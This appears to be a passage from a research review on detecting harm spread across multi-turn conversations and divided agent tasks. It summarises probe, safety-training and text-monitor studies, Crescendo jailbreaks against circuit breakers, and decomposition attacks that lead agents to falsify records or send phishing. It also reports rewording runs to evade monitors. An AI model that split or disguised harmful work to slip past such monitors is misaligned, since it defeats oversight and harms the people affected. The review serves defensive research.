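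The original probes responded to more than vocabulary. Schwarz also trained two classifiers on the text alone, one using words and the other short sequences of characters. They scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, so vocabulary alone is enough to score well there. On the pairs they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to guessing. The probes scored 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs, which suggests that they had learned something about purpose, though too little to overcome the effect of topic.

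Content-trained probes can do much better than those in the table. For three of the models, Schwarz fitted further probes on about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, none of them from the 70 pairs, using methods that account for how activations vary within the harmful and harmless groups. With thresholds set on additional requests from the same collection, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On three further sets of pairs, they caught 56% to 91% and flagged 5% to 14%. The data, the method and the prompt format all changed together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Even the lowest of these false-positive rates, 5% of requests, would be far too high for a busy service.

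Probes trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest did better still, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. Word-based classifiers trained in the same way reached about 0.955, so these scores don't prove that the probes had learned to recognize purpose. Language models wrote the pairs, and the harmful and harmless requests evidently differ in wording that a classifier can learn. Schwarz alone labeled them. A language model used as a second judge matched 94% of the labels, but rated the two requests in each pair as similar in form only about 72% of the time.

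### Probes misled by a few technical terms

Some of the reliance on vocabulary may come from how a probe combines token scores into one decision. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, point out that taking the maximum over all tokens biases a probe towards the most alarming token. They trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, and removed training examples that could be identified from telltale words. Probes that took every token into account did best, but the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate.

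*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness in probes for biological and chemical weapons. In one example, an existing probe raises an alarm when a novelist looking for a fictional disease name mentions "Neo-Ebola". Its developers had already trained it on many harmless conversations about biology, so He, Sel and colleagues changed how the probe combines its scores.

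Their probe scores each token and averages the scores over every stretch of 16 consecutive tokens, called a window. During training, the score for a whole exchange (a user's message and the model's answer) is

z = (sum of the K highest window averages) / K, with K = 8.

A harmful exchange must have several high-scoring windows, and training on a harmless exchange lowers the scores of its eight highest-scoring windows together. A second term penalizes uneven scores within harmless exchanges, so that one technical word raises the score less sharply. He and colleagues leave harmful exchanges out of this penalty because the evidence of harm may sit in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration.

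Each 16-token window starts one token after the previous one, so eight neighboring windows cover only 23 tokens. The method therefore favors sustained evidence over isolated words, but it doesn't require evidence from distant parts of a text.

He and colleagues mainly report a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, this score rose from 65.4% for the earlier probe to 78.8% with the eight-window rule, and to 82.2% when the penalty was added. They also report a 35.55% improvement in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

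The biology result is an average over two very different test sets. The new probe scored 96.0% when the harmless conversations were a sample of everyday chats, but only 68.3% when they were also about biology. As in Schwarz's experiment, the task was much harder when the harmful and harmless conversations shared a topic.

Another test used 448 innocent prompts that contained terms associated with biological weapons, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe did worse on these, and the new method's ordinary AUROC was only 1.5 points higher than the earlier probe's on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 points higher on Qwen3-8B. A fine-tuned text classifier also did worse, so reliance on vocabulary isn't unique to probes. Most of the probes also flagged players' requests for tips on a video game about spreading a virus.

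### False alarms and misses in agent runs

None of these experiments tested a content-trained probe on a task that an attacker had divided into harmless-looking steps, so any conclusions about such tasks are predictions. The safer prediction is that these probes will raise false alarms on harmless agent work. An agent that helps a security team may read malware reports, test a patch and write up an incident, which fills its context with the vocabulary of an attack. He and colleagues found that even their improved probe did worse in professional conversations full of technical terms, particularly long ones, and an agent run can be much longer. Training on agent traces may reduce the problem, since the trace-trained probe of Alfano and colleagues flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

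A probe is likely to miss harmful work described in neutral words. The five requests in the safety-log example are about dates, columns and old copies. If a probe's score depends mostly on topic and vocabulary, all five should score low. An operator who raises the threshold to stop interrupting the security team would make such misses more likely, just as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example above lets the embezzler through.

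Even a probe that responded perfectly to stated purpose could miss the falsified log. Schwarz labeled requests by the action they openly ask for, and an employee correcting an honest typing error would also ask the agent to enter 28 March. Only the context distinguishes the two cases, such as an inspection certificate dated in May that the agent has already read. The activations at the third request might reflect the conflict between the dates, but a probe trained on single requests has no examples from which to learn to use that information.

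## Harm approached gradually over a conversation

The closest direct tests of whether a single-turn defense works over many turns use conversations without tools. In the attacks tested, the user begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a harmful goal. The conversation ends with an answer that would be openly harmful by itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. These attacks should therefore be easier to detect than the falsified safety log, where even the last step looks harmless.

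### One answer read with more or less history

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studies Crescendo, an attack that builds on the model's own replies until the model gives an answer it would normally refuse. The paper examines the attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on the version of that model that Zou and colleagues had protected with circuit breakers.

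They tested the attack by having a second language model make 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt. A third model judged success against written criteria. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the protected one. Zou and colleagues' single-turn attacks had succeeded against the protected model only 3.8% of the time.

The circuit breakers helped much more with some goals than with others. The attack success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions on making an incendiary weapon, but only from 83.3% to 75.0% for a phishing email, and it rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for illegal firearm modifications. With at most 20 attempts per goal, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

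The judge model's verdicts on which attacks succeeded didn't always match the researchers' own, so they carried out five successful attacks on the protected model by hand to study them more closely. When they asked the protected model directly for the same five things, it refused or produced nonsense.

The analysis keeps the final harmful answer fixed and varies how much of the preceding conversation the model reads. The input is the last k exchanges, so k = 1 includes only the last question and answer, and k = n includes the whole conversation. Any change in the activations on the answer's words must therefore come from the earlier exchanges.

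To interpret the activations, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe for each model. They took 2,400 request-and-answer pairs from the harmful set used to train the circuit breakers and 2,400 from the harmless set. Each probe was a small neural network that learned to predict, from the activation at a single token of an answer, which set the token came from. The probes classified 99.7% and 99.9% of test tokens correctly. These figures may be inflated, because the researchers appear to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same answer in both the training and test data.

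With more earlier exchanges in context, the probes for both models tended to classify fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The share usually fell most sharply when just one earlier exchange was added. The firearm conversation was an exception, perhaps because the training data contained little like it. With the full conversation in context, the activations were closer to those of the harmless set. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the harmful goal considerably raised the share of the same tokens classified as harmful in every case.

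Two further experiments tested which parts of the history matter. In one, the researchers put the whole conversation into a single user message. The probe results barely changed, and the model still gave a harmful answer for four of the five goals. The effect therefore depends on the conversation's content, not its division into turns. In the other, they prevented the model from using its own earlier replies. This raised the harmful share in some conversations but made little difference in others, where the user's questions were probably responsible.

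### Why the circuit breakers didn't act

Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a possible explanation. No question in the conversation is explicitly harmful, so at each turn the activations stay in the region typical of harmless text and the model answers. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything the model needs to produce the harmful answer, but the activations still resemble those on harmless text. If this remains true while the model writes the harmful answer, circuit-breaker training does not teach the model to disrupt that answer.

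The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. All five conversations were successful attacks, so there is no comparison with conversations that the circuit breakers stopped. The researchers also didn't put harmless small talk before the harmful answer as a test, so a longer context might account for some of the drop. They acknowledge that the probe may respond to some other difference between its training data and Crescendo conversations. They didn't run the probe on any harmless conversations, so the study gives no false-positive rate.

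The probes usually flagged the most tokens when the model's input included the least history. An operator might therefore catch some of these attacks by running the model again on the last exchange alone. This wouldn't help with the safety log, because a request to delete old copies looks even more innocent without the earlier steps.

### Harm in the user's messages

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, a later study by Husieva and Alvarez (2026), found that harm becomes easier to detect as a conversation goes on. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with Crescendo and two other automated attacks, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. They read the activation at the last token of the user's message instead of the activations at the tokens of the model's answer.

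They computed one safety direction from 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, each presented alone. They computed another from the final messages of attack conversations and of harmless conversations built from the same requests. They then tested the directions on conversations about 50 new harmful goals and 50 new harmless ones.

AUROC generally rose from early to late turns, especially for the direction computed from conversations. It was highest when the model saw the full history and generally fell when the researchers removed the history or packed it into one message. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

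The two studies are compatible because they looked at different tokens and fitted their detectors to different data. Together they suggest that a model's activations can contain information about harm in a conversation even when a probe trained on content misses it.

Some of the increase in AUROC may arise simply because later messages in an attack state the harmful intent more explicitly, a possibility Husieva and Alvarez point out. Their harmful and harmless test goals also differ in topic. They chose harmful goals that scored highest on a moderation filter, while the harmless goals include roasting a turkey and explaining why Napoleon invaded Russia. Schwarz's probes did almost perfectly on a similarly broad test but much worse on pairs of requests about the same topic.

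Training on conversations may also fail to protect against attacks missing from the training data. Husieva and Alvarez computed directions from different attacks and found low to moderate cosine similarity between them. A direction from one attack detected the others moderately well, though transfer involving X-Teaming was weaker. Husieva and Alvarez did not test a defense.

### Probes trained on conversations

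*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) measures how much retraining can help probes in conversations, though its probes detect questions that lack the information needed to answer them rather than harm. For three of four models, probes trained on single questions had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.55 on conversations, about as good as guessing or worse. Probes trained on conversation turns reached 0.925 to 0.935. A classifier that only counted words could also partly predict which questions lacked information, so vocabulary may explain some of that success.

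The best figures for harm come from Kramár and colleagues, who included conversations in the training data for their cyberattack probes. The harmful conversations begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and escalate to an explicitly malicious request. The harmless ones discuss security over several turns without becoming malicious. The table gives error rates in percent, with a text monitor for comparison.

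| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Escalating conversations missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.58 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Text monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 8.58 | 13.51 | 19.67 |

The selected probe's miss rate was about three times as high for escalating conversations as for short attacks, even though its training data included both. The moving-average probe missed few conversations but flagged three quarters of the harmless ones. Every rate in the last column is a multiple of 1/61, so the test probably included only 61 harmless conversations, and the smaller differences are uncertain.

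These conversations are deliberately difficult, and the selected probe flagged only 0.7% of ordinary short requests. But a service for security professionals could hardly interrupt one in nine of their conversations. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of multi-turn conversations.

### What a low training loss can guarantee

Some researchers have studied theoretically when training on single requests must also make a model safer in conversation. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk, R, of a conversation with T turns as the expected number of unsafe replies. R ranges from 0 for a model that always replies safely to T for one that never does.

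They prove in Proposition 3.1 that a low loss on single-turn training data can't by itself put a useful limit on this risk. The proof uses two models that behave identically on every training request. If an attacker opens with a message longer than any of those requests, no stage of the conversation appears in the training data. In such conversations, one model gives only safe replies and the other only unsafe ones. The two models have equal training loss, but the first has a risk of 0 and the second a risk of T.

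The proposition also covers how small risks accumulate. If the chance of an unsafe reply is at least p at every turn before the first failure, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 5% and T = 10, this lower bound is about 40%.

Training that compares whole answers can make a harmful answer much less likely just by making its first word less likely. If an attacker gets the model past that word, the rest of the answer may be as likely as before.

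The proposition rules out a guarantee, but training may still work. Real models generalize beyond their training data, and the two models in the proof are extreme cases invented for the argument. Adding a finite set of conversations to the training data wouldn't provide a guarantee either, because the argument applies to any finite set of examples.

### A bound that depends on intent

A guarantee therefore needs assumptions about how training carries over. Theorem 3.3 in *TRACE* supplies them and gives the bound

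R_new ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] B_base + L.

The theorem looks at each position in the model's replies and asks how likely the next token is to be unsafe. It pairs positions in a conversation with positions in harmful training answers whose requests express the same harmful intent. A position is "covered" if it has such a partner and training made unsafe tokens sufficiently unlikely there. The symbols mean the following:

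- R_new is the expected number of unsafe replies by the trained model when someone attacks it.
- B_base, the base budget, is the original model's probability of an unsafe next token, added up over all positions in the conversation.
- ρ (rho) is the share of the base budget that lies at covered positions.
- Δ (delta) measures how much training suppressed unsafe tokens at the training examples. Their probability fell to at most e^(−Δ) of its original value, so Δ = 3 means at most about 5%.
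- ε (epsilon) measures how imperfectly the training examples stand in for the conversation. Unsafe probabilities may be up to e^ε times as high in the conversation as in the example for the trained model, and up to e^ε times as high in the example as in the conversation for the original model.
- L, the leakage, is the unsafe probability that training added at uncovered positions.

For a covered position, the proof combines three bounds. The trained model's unsafe probability at that position is at most e^ε times its unsafe probability at the matching training example. At that example, the trained model's unsafe probability is at most e^(−Δ) times the original model's. The original model's unsafe probability at the example is at most e^ε times its unsafe probability at the position in the conversation. Multiplying these factors shows that the trained model's unsafe probability at a covered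 position is at most e^(2ε − Δ) times the original model's. For uncovered positions, the original probability stays in the sum and L accounts for any increase.

Suppose that ρ = 0.6, Δ = 3 and L = 0. The table shows how the bound changes with ε.

| ε | Largest allowed mismatch, e^ε | Factor multiplying the base budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.62 |
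| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 1.00 |

With ε = 0.5, the exponent is 1 − 3 = −2 and the factor is 1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.135), or about 0.48. With ε = 1.5, the exponent is zero and the bound gives no reduction. The bound gives a reduction only when the suppression Δ exceeds 2ε. Even unlimited suppression could only bring the factor down to 0.4, because 40% of the budget lies at uncovered positions.

The theorem measures the base budget on the trained model's conversations, using the original model's probability of producing an unsafe token at each position the trained model reached. The original model's own conversations could have gone differently, since an attacker who meets a refusal may try another approach. A factor of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that training halved the risk.

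The budget also sums probabilities over many tokens, so it can exceed the number of turns. If it were 30 for a ten-turn conversation, a factor of 0.48 would give a bound of 14.4 unsafe replies, which is uninformative because the conversation can contain only ten. The bound is useful for the attack success rate only if the whole right-hand side is below 1. Li, Li and colleagues don't estimate ρ, ε or L for any model, so the theorem identifies what has to transfer but doesn't show that it does.

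### Tests on seven multi-turn attacks

The same paper introduces a training method called TRACE and compares it with seven others. All eight were trained on the same 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer and a rejected one. The training data included no conversations. TRACE changes the probabilities of tokens and applies no loss to activations. In safe answers, it gives extra weight to tokens that lead into a refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot help". It finds these tokens by comparing the original model with a copy stripped of its tendency to refuse. In rejected answers, it targets selected tokens together with likely alternatives.

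Of the seven other methods, only X-Boundary acts on activations. The rest train the model to imitate safe answers, to prefer them over rejected ones, or to do both while unlearning the rejected answers.

Li, Li and colleagues trained five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and ran seven multi-turn attacks on each. Two of the attacks replay fixed user messages, and five adapt to the model's replies. An attack succeeds if a judge model marks at least one turn as successful. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the seven attacks.

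| Model | Original | X-Boundary | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 57.5 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 60.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 52.7 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 59.9 (doubtful) | 50.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 54.7 | 34.4 |

On every model, each attack succeeded least often against TRACE. The average success rate over all five models was 29.0% with TRACE, compared with 51.9% with the best competing method on each model. Training on single requests can therefore make a model much safer in conversation, although X-Teaming still succeeded 76.7% of the time against TRACE on Qwen-3.5-9B.

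Five of the seven other methods made Llama-3.1-8B slightly more vulnerable, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. These were X-Boundary, ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers, B-DPO, Uni-DPO and DOOR. All seven made Qwen-3.6-27B more vulnerable, by 7.5 to 12.3 points.

The results in *X-Boundary* (2025) are the most relevant to representation-level defenses. The paper reports that its method cut ActorAttack's success rate by more than 40% on three models, using a defense set built from multi-turn conversations. When Li, Li and colleagues used the method with their single requests as training data, ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 58.2% to 57.3%. This suggests that the method needs conversations in its training data, but the two papers used different test set-ups.

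X-Boundary also performed unevenly on single-turn attacks in the *TRACE* experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced one attack's success rate from 18.6% to 12.8% but raised another's from 2.5% to 7.4%. The 400 examples or the default settings may have suited it badly. A defense that hardly works on single requests provides little evidence about whether its protection transfers to conversations.

The comparison has other problems. The multi-turn results listed for the original Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B on all seven attacks, which looks like a copying error. One competing method, W-DOOR, has the same results on Qwen-3.6-27B as on Llama-3.1-8B for six of the seven attacks. Li, Li and colleagues also tuned TRACE's settings on Llama-3.1-8B using the benchmarks they report, but ran three of its competitors, including X-Boundary, with default settings. TRACE's advantage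 is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but small differences between the other methods mean little.

TRACE also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmless requests, raising its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest from 5.5% to 17.2%. At a milder setting, the model refused 12.2% of these prompts and the average attack success rate was 31.3%. At a stronger setting, it refused 47.5% and the attack success rate was 23.6%. Li, Li and colleagues didn't measure refusals in long harmless conversations.

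### When no training example has the same intent

The attacks in these experiments pursue goals that a person could state in one sentence, such as writing a phishing email. A developer can put a request for a phishing email in the training data, and the theorem can be applied to that request paired with a conversation that approaches the same goal gradually. The proof doesn't depend on how training suppresses unsafe tokens, so in principle it also covers circuit breakers, but it doesn't cover a probe that leaves the model unchanged.

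The safety log may not contain such a pair, because the harmful intent of the request to enter 28 March is recognizable only in context. If no training example expresses the same intent, the position is uncovered. If this is true of every step, ρ is zero and the factor is 1, however well the model refuses openly harmful requests.

A developer could add a direct request to falsify a safety log. The match would then have the right intent, but the two situations might still be too different. Suppose that after training, the probability of an unsafe next token is 1% for the direct request and 90% at the third step of the divided task. These differ by a factor of 90, so ε must be at least 4.5, and Δ would have to exceed 9 for the bound to guarantee any reduction. But a probability that is now 1% can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100, so Δ is at most 4.6. The bound would therefore guarantee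 no reduction, even though the training had worked well on the direct request.

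## Red-teaming agents with divided tasks, and what text monitors catch

In 2026, researchers built several benchmarks that spread an agent's harmful task over one session. They measured how often agents completed the task and how often text-reading defenses detected it. None of these defenses reads activations, but an operator could use them instead of a probe. A probe costs far less to run, so it only needs to come reasonably close to their performance.

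### The same task in one turn and in several

Li and colleagues took most of MT-AgentRisk's 365 harmful tasks from existing benchmarks. The agents in these tasks use a file system, a web browser, a command line, a database or the note-taking service Notion. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each task and a catalogue of methods for spreading harm over turns, and the model picked a method and used it to rewrite the task. They then read every rewritten task and had the model redo any that had lost its harmful purpose.

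Only about 30% of the rewritten tasks divide the harmful action, and the rest disguise it. In some of the divided tasks, the agent explicitly joins the parts near the end. In others, the agent carries out the parts in order and the harm builds up in the files or the system it is changing, as in the safety-log example.

GPT-4.1 judged whether an agent had completed, refused or failed each task. The table gives attack success rates, the percentage of tasks completed. The last column shows the rates with ToolShield, a defense the same researchers developed.

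| Model | One turn | Several turns | Several turns with ToolShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7 | 71.8 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 39.7 | 21.1 |
| Seed-1.6 | 63.3 | 73.2 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.5 | 78.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 55.1 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.2 | 84.9 | 55.1 |

Every model completed more tasks when the harm was spread over several turns. But four of the six completed more than half of the tasks even when the user stated the whole task at once, so spreading the harm explains only part of the high rates in the middle column. Spreading it made the most difference to Claude, which refused 44% of the original tasks and 15% of the rewritten ones. All six models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

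Dividing a task worked about as well as disguising it. Claude completed 69.4% of the divided tasks and 73.2% of the disguised ones, a difference within the margin of error. Averaged over the six models, attacks in which harm builds up in data files through ordinary steps succeeded least often, at 63.4%. This comparison is rough because the rewriting model chose a method to suit each task.

Longer conversations also made Claude less safe. On 70 tasks, dividing the harm more finely into ten turns raised the attack success rate from 14.3% to 58.6%. Inserting unrelated simple requests between the original turns also raised it, but by less, so part of the effect seems to come from length alone.

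Human attackers did even better than the rewriting model. Four experts who had never seen the catalogue divided 100 tasks by hand, and Claude's completion rate rose from 39% to 93%.

### Preparing an agent for its tools

ToolShield adds safety lessons to the agent's context. Before deployment, the agent reads a new tool's documentation and lists the functions that could cause harm. It writes single-turn and multi-turn test tasks that misuse those functions and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. It then reviews each run and writes short lessons about what to recognize and refuse. The lessons for all five tools take up about 2,500 to 6,400 tokens.

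The lessons lowered the attack success rate by an average of 30 percentage points. Claude's rate fell by 50 points and Gemini's by only 19. On the tasks that the experts had divided, Claude's completion rate fell from 93% to 18%, although ToolShield had no access to their work. Agents with ToolShield refused only 36.1% of tasks like the safety log, where harm builds up in data files through a series of ordinary steps. This was the lowest refusal rate for any method in the catalogue.

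Claude refused none of 170 harmless tasks, with or without the lessons. It also completed ten harmless tasks that the researchers had designed to resemble what the lessons forbid. This is encouraging, but the true refusal rate on harmless tasks could be as high as 1.7% (at 95% confidence). On the imaginary service above, that would mean 1,700 refusals in 100,000 harmless runs a day.

Li and colleagues compared ToolShield with two kinds of external guard on a sample of 100 multi-turn tasks. The attack success rate on Claude was 88% with no defense and 85% with LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guards that check prompts and actions. The rate was 16% when a second copy of Claude checked each step of the run against a safety policy. ToolShield alone reduced it to 15% at about half the cost, and combining ToolShield with the second copy of Claude reduced it to 7%.

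The large gap between the external guards suggests that the conversation contained enough evidence and that LlamaFirewall missed it. But the researchers give no false-positive rate for the Claude guard, so some of its advantage may come from blocking more often overall, even when nothing is harmful.

ToolShield does not perform best in every test. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports results on smaller open-weight models, where 20% to 34% of attacks succeeded against the better of ToolShield and another defense. Under 8% succeeded against the paper's own defense, which was trained on traces.

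### Guard models that read only the requests

A guard model is a text monitor trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four guard models on 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer. In a typical task, the agent must find out why a check fails and fill in the missing parts of a file. Each step looks like routine maintenance, but the agent can pass the check only by doing something harmful.

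The guards read the first step of each task, then the first two together, and so on. Their input included the instructions to the agent but none of its actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each guard labeled unsafe. The four-step column covers only the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps, so its figures can exceed those in the last column.

| Guard model | First step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps | All steps |
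|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.1 | 11.6 | 22.0 | 35.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 2.3 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.9 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 16.2 |

Joining the steps helped every guard, but even the best one missed nearly three quarters of the complete tasks. Feng and colleagues blame the guards' training data more than their size. The three Qwen3Guard models flagged about the same share, although the largest has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Llama Guard 3, which is the same size as the largest of these, flagged considerably more.

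Training only on single messages may explain why some guards miss harm that depends on how several instructions fit together. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) notes that guards such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard judge a prompt or a response, while newer ones such as AgentDoG learn to assess full agent trajectories.

But the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. The guards' categories of harm may not cover misuse of a computer, and some of the evidence may be in the agent's actions, which the guards didn't see. With one model, a judge labeled 23% to 34% of runs harmful after only the first step, depending on the harness. The judge knew the harmful objective, which may have made early actions look worse.

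The guards also output only a label of safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues report neither an AUROC nor a false-positive rate, so it's unclear how well the guards could rank harmful tasks above harmless ones.

Results on another benchmark suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. Pramod and colleagues let the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard read the agent's messages and tool results as well, and set its threshold to flag at most 10% of harmless trajectories. It caught 69% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 83%, or 89% after the researchers replaced its harm categories with a list written for the benchmark. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each change helped, but Qwen3Guard can do better than 16% without retraining.

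Agents' behavior on AgentHazard also varied with the harness. Agents using the model Kimi-K2 behaved harmfully in 24.6% of runs in Claude Code, 71.1% in OpenClaw and 90.0% in IFlow, according to the judge. An operator therefore can't infer an agent's safety from tests of the same model in another harness.

### When the alarm comes

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the damage and for a good reason. DecomposedHarm, the dataset introduced in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, measures only whether the alarm comes in time. It divides each harmful task into three to thirteen requests and marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable. An alarm at or before that request counts as a success, even if it comes at the first request, when there may be nothing to object to.

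Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark from DecomposedHarm's 582 harmful and 583 harmless lists of requests. The lists contain only the user's messages, so the team had Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, write the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results. They also made a second version of each harmful run with harmless requests mixed in.

They then defined a harm window with a beginning and an end. It opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to a concretely harmful action. It closes at X, the tool call that carries out the overall goal. If t is the position of the monitor's first alarm, the interval credit for the run is

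1 if E ≤ t ≤ X, and 0 otherwise.

In the phishing run described earlier, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the fraudulent email, and closes at message 68. Half of the windows for decomposition attacks last ten messages or fewer. In the safety-log example, the window would probably open when the agent announces that it will save the working sheet over the log, and close when it deletes the old copies. An alarm at the false date, one request earlier, would be too early, because an unused draft counts as harmless under the labeling rules.

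The next table shows how four text monitors using Gemma performed. Each scored messages from 1 to 10 and raised an alarm when a score reached the threshold. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless trajectories.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUROC | Harmful runs caught | First alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message | Agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
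| Whole history | Intent of all the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Whole history | Agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations selected from the history | Suspicion about the agent | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the history raised the share of harmful runs caught from 78% to over 93%, but the best of these monitors raised its first alarm inside the window only half the time. The last column is optimistic because the researchers picked the threshold that gave the best timing on the test runs. When they set the threshold on separate harmless runs, the figure fell to 36% on average for the best monitor and to 3.5% for the monitor judging overall intent.

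Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, and at most 3% of harmful runs had a first alarm after the window. The monitor judging overall intent often reacted to the user's request, just before the agent acted on it. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raised its result from 16.6% to 41.0%.

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 other early alarms. Eighteen concerned preparation that the labeling rules exclude, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for someone's passwords. Many operators would want to know about these, so a monitor with low interval credit can still be useful, but its alarms often don't mean that the agent has begun to do harm.

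Early alarms are also common when nobody intends harm. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models as monitors on 1,139 runs in which a careless agent heads towards an accident. An interruption counted as timely if it came at or after the first sign of danger but before the step that would make the harm irreversible. The best model interrupted in time and named the right kind of risk in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%.

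Sun and colleagues attribute much of the smaller models' apparent skill to alarming words. When they replaced these words with neutral ones, the open-weight models lost most of their ability to anticipate harm, while the leading closed models kept theirs.

### When the agent refuses

A monitor may also react to a harmful request that the agent goes on to refuse. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 of the harmful runs up to a chosen point and had the agent refuse there. They made three copies of each run, one with the refusal at the start of the harm window, one at the point where the agent would have committed to the overall goal, and one in between.

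In the first kind of copy, the agent never takes a concretely harmful action. Yet the Gemma monitor that reads only the current message flagged 28% of these runs, and the one that judges the latest action given the whole history flagged 47%. At the thresholds used, each monitor flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs.

The monitor that judges overall intent flagged 95%. It gave the refusal an average score of 9.3 out of 10, perhaps because a message declining to help with fraud confirms that the tasks looked like fraud. The monitors that judge the agent's action gave the refusal the lowest possible score, so their alarms came from earlier messages.

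Whether these alarms are errors depends on the operator's aim. The user did try to assemble a harmful task, so the alarms would help an operator looking for malicious accounts. If the operator only wants to stop harmful actions, the alarms waste reviewers' time, because the agent was about to stop anyway. A probe that responded to the model's recognition of harm would have the same problem, since a model usually has to recognize harm to refuse it.

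### Limits of the synthetic runs

Gemma wrote all the agents' messages and tool results for the decomposition runs, and no tool was real. Gemma was given the harmful goal and sometimes had the agent pursue it before the user had asked, which could have left clues that a real run wouldn't contain. To check, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful runs without giving it the goal. The AUROC over the first eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881, so this leak probably doesn't explain the good results, though other clues may remain.

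The timing labels are less certain. Claude Opus 5 labeled the start of each harm window, and a model from another company picked the same message in only 27 of 40 runs. Claude also found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful runs. The researchers left these runs out of the timing results but kept them in the AUROC.

Stored runs also can't show how an attacker would adapt. When the researchers had a model reword the runs to avoid detection without changing the harmful actions, at most 5 of 40 runs went undetected. But they cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a benchmark of attacks by the agent itself, in which a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor missed half of the 40 attacks in all ten trials at a 1% false-positive rate. Attackers who misuse someone else's agent have less control over its actions, so their success rate would probably fall between these results.

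### From text to activations

Pramod and colleagues compared monitors with and without the earlier messages on nine models. Seeing those messages raised the AUROC for decomposition attacks on all nine, by 0.03 to 0.09. Mixing harmless requests into the harmful runs changed the Gemma monitors' AUROC by no more than 0.012. A good text monitor can evidently pick out harmful requests from among unrelated ones, even though similar padding made Claude more willing to complete harmful tasks.

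Scoring the current message alone gives an AUROC of 0.90, which means that many of these runs contain an openly suspicious step. The history should matter more on *DecompBench*, where each part looks harmless.

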